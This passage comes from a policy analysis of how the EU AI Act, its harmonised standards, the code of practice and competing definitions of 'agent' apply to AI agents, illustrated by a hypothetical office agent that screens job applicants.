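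Only this citation produces the presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's 2025 request, high-risk systems that follow a cited standard "are to be presumed to be in conformity" with the essential requirements it covers. The provider must still comply with the law, but an authority that doubts an agent's compliance has to show what is wrong with the agent. A provider can also prove compliance without following the standard.

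A standard cannot amend the Act and is not supposed to interpret it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist it uses to review standards. Under that checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of a company.

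CEN-CENELEC can tell the office agent's provider how to defend against hidden instructions, but it cannot decide whether the Act's term "adversarial examples" covers such instructions. It can require the provider to build in a way for the manager to review rejections, but it has less scope to require that a manager read them.

Reproducible tests are possible for an agent, but they need many runs. Suppose an agent handles 74% of vacancies well and a laboratory tries it on *n* simulated vacancies. If the results are independent, 95% of such tests will give a score within about

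1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / *n*)

of the true rate. With 100 vacancies this is 8.6 percentage points, so one laboratory could report 66% and another 82% for the same agent. With 1,000 vacancies it is 2.7 points. A standard that named the metric but not the number of runs would leave the provider free to repeat a small test until it liked the answer.

### The standards so far

Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers how a company that provides AI systems sets up and maintains its internal procedures. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and published it that month. It gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it became applicable, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*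 dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

The office agent's provider can use EN 18286 to show that it has proper procedures, such as those for approving a new version of the model. The standard gives no presumption that the agent is accurate, robust or secure. The Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, but rejected it because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

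The standards that would cover the agent itself are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set by the Commission's first request, made in May 2023. The Commission made a second request in June 2025, for which the European Parliament gives a deadline of August 2025 and the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The Council's date is more plausible, since two months would hardly have been enough, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

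The drafts on risk management and logging went out for enquiry in May 2026. Germany's consultation on the CEN-CENELEC risk management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November. EN 18286 was cited about nine months after its enquiry ended. At that pace, providers could rely on the risk management standard from about August 2027, less than four months before the high-risk duties begin.

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that their technical board took two decisions that autumn to help the committee finish. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, the standards bodies can publish it without a final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they then address comments from the enquiry in the next version.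 They call the measure exceptional and temporary. Nannini and colleagues report that it applies to the six most delayed drafts, with completion planned for the end of 2026, although the cybersecurity and logging standards are already expected later than that.

With this shortcut, an expert who points out during the enquiry that a test makes no sense for an agent may have to wait until the second edition for a correction. In the meantime, a provider could follow the first edition and be presumed to comply with any requirement it covers. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite a weak standard, and Parliament or a member state can formally object after the citation. But refusing would leave providers without a standard when their duties begin, so the Commission will be under pressure to accept the standard it receives.

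If the European Commission does refuse, it can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. In February it had no plans to write any, but said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

### Why the drafts say little about agents

CEN and CENELEC created their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Companies were not yet selling agents for office work then, or when the Commission requested standards in 2023. The committee's programme follows the Act's articles, with separate drafts on topics such as risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

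That division is awkward for agents. A rule that stops the office agent from emailing strangers is a security measure, a form of oversight and a way to control risk, so it belongs in three drafts written by different groups. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and among the main problems they found were the relationship between the standards and the level of detail. Portail Qualité lists a planned technical report on the overview and architecture of the standards, which may help providers see how they fit together.

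Opinions differ on whether the standards will deal adequately with agents. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati are senior associates there, so this conclusion doesn't independently confirm their criticism. Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that the drafters have publicly recognised agents as a distinct challenge, and they argue that any serious standard on oversight or cybersecurity has to deal with systems that take many steps on their own. Even if they are right about what a good standard must contain, the committee may not write one.

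### The dispute over who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and companies supply many of the experts who write their standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The group argued that the people who write harmonised standards should work as openly as lawmakers, because the Court of Justice treated such standards as part of EU law in its 2016 judgment *James Elliott Construction*. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

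The European Commission (2025) told the group in January that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies write or how they work. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and reviewing the result, but said it could not interfere with the technical content of a standard that met the legal requirements. Seven of its officials observe the committee and advise on the law, but they do not vote or write the text.

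The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. It added that industry's active participation is reasonable because industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards.

The questionnaire is inconclusive, partly because it counts people without measuring their influence. A company that pays someone to work on standards full time will usually have more influence than a volunteer who attends when possible. "Independents" may also include the consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wants to identify. Outsiders can't check, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. However, a small-business organisation leads the working group on risk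 and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. The EU pays the confederation about €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, including AI.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before it approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to push for more openness, and publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

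The public has better access to finished standards than to drafts. Euronews (2024) reported that the Court of Justice, in a case brought by two non-profit organisations, found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing finished standards. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards it has cited, because drafts have no legal effect. Anyone may comment on a draft during its enquiry, but DIN charged at least €173.40 for a copy of the risk management draft.

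The dispute matters for agents because some of the open choices are not technical. An engineer can estimate how many qualified applicants an agent will wrongly reject, but has no special authority to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry involvement, combined with the discretion providers already have, could weaken the limits on agents. Companies know most about how agents fail in practice, so excluding them would be a poor solution. Publishing the experts' employers and clients would let others judge the advice without losing that knowledge.

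### The code of practice for models

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers the model inside an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the code clarifies how model providers should identify and reduce agents' systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. They find that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse, whereas the code sets out extensive measures for cybersecurity and against misuse.

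The code can do little for the warehouse applicants. If the firm that licensed out the office agent's model has signed the code, and the model is powerful enough, the firm should consider whether agents built on the model could help criminals attack computer networks. An unfair shortlist in one warehouse is not a risk on that scale, and the company that sells the office agent is not a model provider.

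The code also has less legal weight than a standard. The European Parliament's researchers note that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was presenting the code as a comparable tool. The code's lesser weight may be acceptable for a subject that changes as quickly as agents, because the Commission can update a code without the long process that a standard requires.

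### Applying the existing words carefully

According to both Nannini and colleagues and the Commission's help site, the present definitions are broad enough to cover agents. Nannini and colleagues see this breadth as intended, because the Act regulates "AI systems, not architectural patterns". They think a provider should spend less time deciding whether its product is an agent and more time compiling an "exhaustive inventory" of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The rules that apply then depend on the field the agent works in, the kind of action it takes, and whose rights the action affects.

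This is good practical advice. The office agent uses the same model and calendar connection to book a meeting room and an interview, but only the interview affects an applicant. An inventory shows that difference, and a provider could turn most of the inventory into a list of permissions. It would be incomplete for an agent that finds new services on the web, unless the provider restricts where the agent can go.

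However, careful application cannot change what a term depends on. The GDPR applies to whatever the office agent does with applicants' data, so an inventory of its actions shows which duties apply. But an inventory does not change how the AI Act classifies a system. A provider could record that customers use the agent to rank applicants and still stay outside the high-risk category by excluding hiring in its documents. Better guidance would help providers who want to comply, but it would not bind those who are content with the loophole. Nannini and colleagues complain that as of early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

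### Regulating what happens after sale

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem goes beyond any one definition. They object to "artifact-centric" regulation, which attaches duties to a separate model or system and assesses it as a finished object. In their view, many risks of agents arise only in use, and responsibility is spread over so many companies that each can blame another. They want regulators to have better tools for monitoring agents in use and intervening when necessary, because occasional checks are not enough.

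For the office agent, this could mean regularly reporting to an authority how many applicants the agent rejects and how many of those rejections a person reverses. If customers started using the agent for hiring, the figures would show it, regardless of the uses described on the website. Regular reporting would also help detect slow changes in the agent's memory, which a single assessment before sale cannot do.

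The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but the provider of an office agent whose permitted uses exclude hiring has neither duty. Monitoring would have to cover more agents than the high-risk rules do, which would require new legislation.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents, and that the division of powers between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action. These findings are the main argument against the continuous monitoring they propose, which would require more experts than occasional checks and more cooperation between the same authorities. It would also let the state see ordinary office work, including applicants' personal data. A law could reduce both the workload and the intrusion by requiring summary figures from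 all providers and detailed logs only after a complaint or an incident, but it would then miss harms that the figures don't show.

### Oversight of the coordinating layer

Another proposal is to direct oversight at the software that coordinates agents. This software divides a task among agents, passes messages between them and often sets which tools each may use. Whoever controls it can record every tool call, block a payment or withdraw an agent's access without understanding the model. Nannini and colleagues want permission limits placed outside the model, and this software is a natural place for them.

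A rule for the coordinating software would help when the office agent starts three copies of itself and hands the ranking to another firm's agent. The company running that software would keep one record of the whole chain, including which agent ranked whom and when the rejections went out. A rejected applicant would then have one company to ask, even if several had contributed to the result.

However, a coordinator can record messages and actions but not the reasons behind them. It can confirm that the ranking agent returned an ordered list, but not whether that agent marked down older applicants. The coordinator's operator may also be the company least able to correct such a fault. When two agents connect through a public directory, they may have no common coordinator, or each side may have its own. A law could require every agent that contacts another to identify its operator and keep a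 log. This would help trace harm afterwards, but it would not give anyone control of the whole chain while the agents are working.

### A separate definition of an agent

Some governments and advisers prefer to refer to agents explicitly. On 22 January 2026 Singapore launched guidance for organisations that use them. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first of its kind. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework covers agents that an organisation builds and those it obtains from others. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

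Lawyers already describe the framework's subject in different ways. Conventus Law emphasises planning and reasoning, while Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* (2026) emphasises adapting to new information and working with other systems. The table compares these descriptions with two others and applies all four to the office agent and to a simple scripted workflow. In the workflow, a program follows only rules that a programmer wrote in advance. It acknowledges each application, rejects anyone who ticked "no forklift licence", and offers everyone else the next free interview slot.

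| Description | Wording | The office agent | The scripted workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventus Law, on Singapore | "independently plan, reason, and take autonomous actions to achieve objectives" | Covered | Not covered, because it does not plan |
| Withers, on Singapore | "take actions, adapt to new information, and interact with other AI agents" and systems | Covered, though it may work alone on some tasks | Not covered, because it is not AI, but doubtful if a language model writes its emails |
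| Nannini and colleagues, on the EU's data protection supervisor | "acting autonomously with limited human interaction to fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks" | Covered if it runs alone, doubtful if it asks before each step | Not covered, because it performs fixed tasks |
| Gardhouse and colleagues | "independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight" | Covered, with the same doubt | Probably not covered, unless filling a vacancy counts as a complex goal |

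All four descriptions are adequate for discussing agents, but none was proposed as statutory text, and two would create a new loophole if they became law. If the definition of an agent requires "limited" human oversight, a provider could add an approval button and argue that its product is no longer an agent. The manager could then click "send all" without reading any of the 190 rejections, and the rules on agents would not apply to them. The law should cover agents regardless of how much oversight they have, and use the level of oversight to determine what their providers must do.

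The scripted workflow helps test whether a definition is too broad. It rejects applicants automatically, and they may be just as disappointed as if an agent had rejected them. But a tester can read its rules and predict every outcome, so duties designed for unpredictable behaviour would add cost without much benefit. The program is harder to classify if a company adds a language model to write the emails. It then contains AI and takes actions, but the model chooses only the words, and the script still decides who gets an interview. A definition based on planning would exclude this program, while one based on taking actions and adapting to information might include it, along with a large share of ordinary business software.

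The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of AI influenced the Act's, took another approach in a February 2026 paper. Nannini and colleagues report that the paper compares features of existing definitions of agentic AI with the OECD's definition of an AI system, and proposes sorting agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. By these measures, an office agent that sends rejections on its own differs from one that only drafts them. This avoids a single sharp boundary, but legislators would still have to decide how much autonomy triggers which duty.

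A definition also has no effect until a rule uses it, so the Omnibus's entry for "Agentic AI" gave providers of agents no new duties. A more useful amendment might regulate an ability directly, for example by requiring a log and a spending limit for any AI system that can make payments or send messages to outsiders without approval. Such a rule would cover the office agent regardless of any statements about hiring on its website. It would also cover many harmless products, so the duties would have to be light.

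### Whether a new definition would date too

The objection to these repairs is that a definition written for today's agents will become outdated, as the older terms did. Many current agents consist of a language model, a loop and a set of tools, and a law that named those parts would be clear for a few years. A developer could then build the loop into the model itself, or have the user press "continue" after every step, and argue that the definition no longer fits. The EU considered a similar approach in 2021, when the Commission proposed defining AI partly through a list of techniques in an annex, which it would have updated by delegated act. Lawmakers replaced the list with the present functional definition.

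The objection is persuasive against definitions that name a system's components, but less so against definitions that name its effects. In ten years, people will still care whether a machine can spend their money or reject their application without human approval, however engineers build it. In Article 15(5), for example, the plain description of inputs designed to cause a mistake has lasted better than the technical term "adversarial examples".

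A definition broad enough to cover new designs may no longer separate agents from other software. The legislature could put the lasting part of the definition, such as acting on the outside world without approval, in the statute and list the actions that matter in an annex. The annex would still go out of date, but the Commission could update it by delegated act, without asking Parliament and the Council to reopen the whole Act. Companies would have to accept that the list could grow while their products were on sale.
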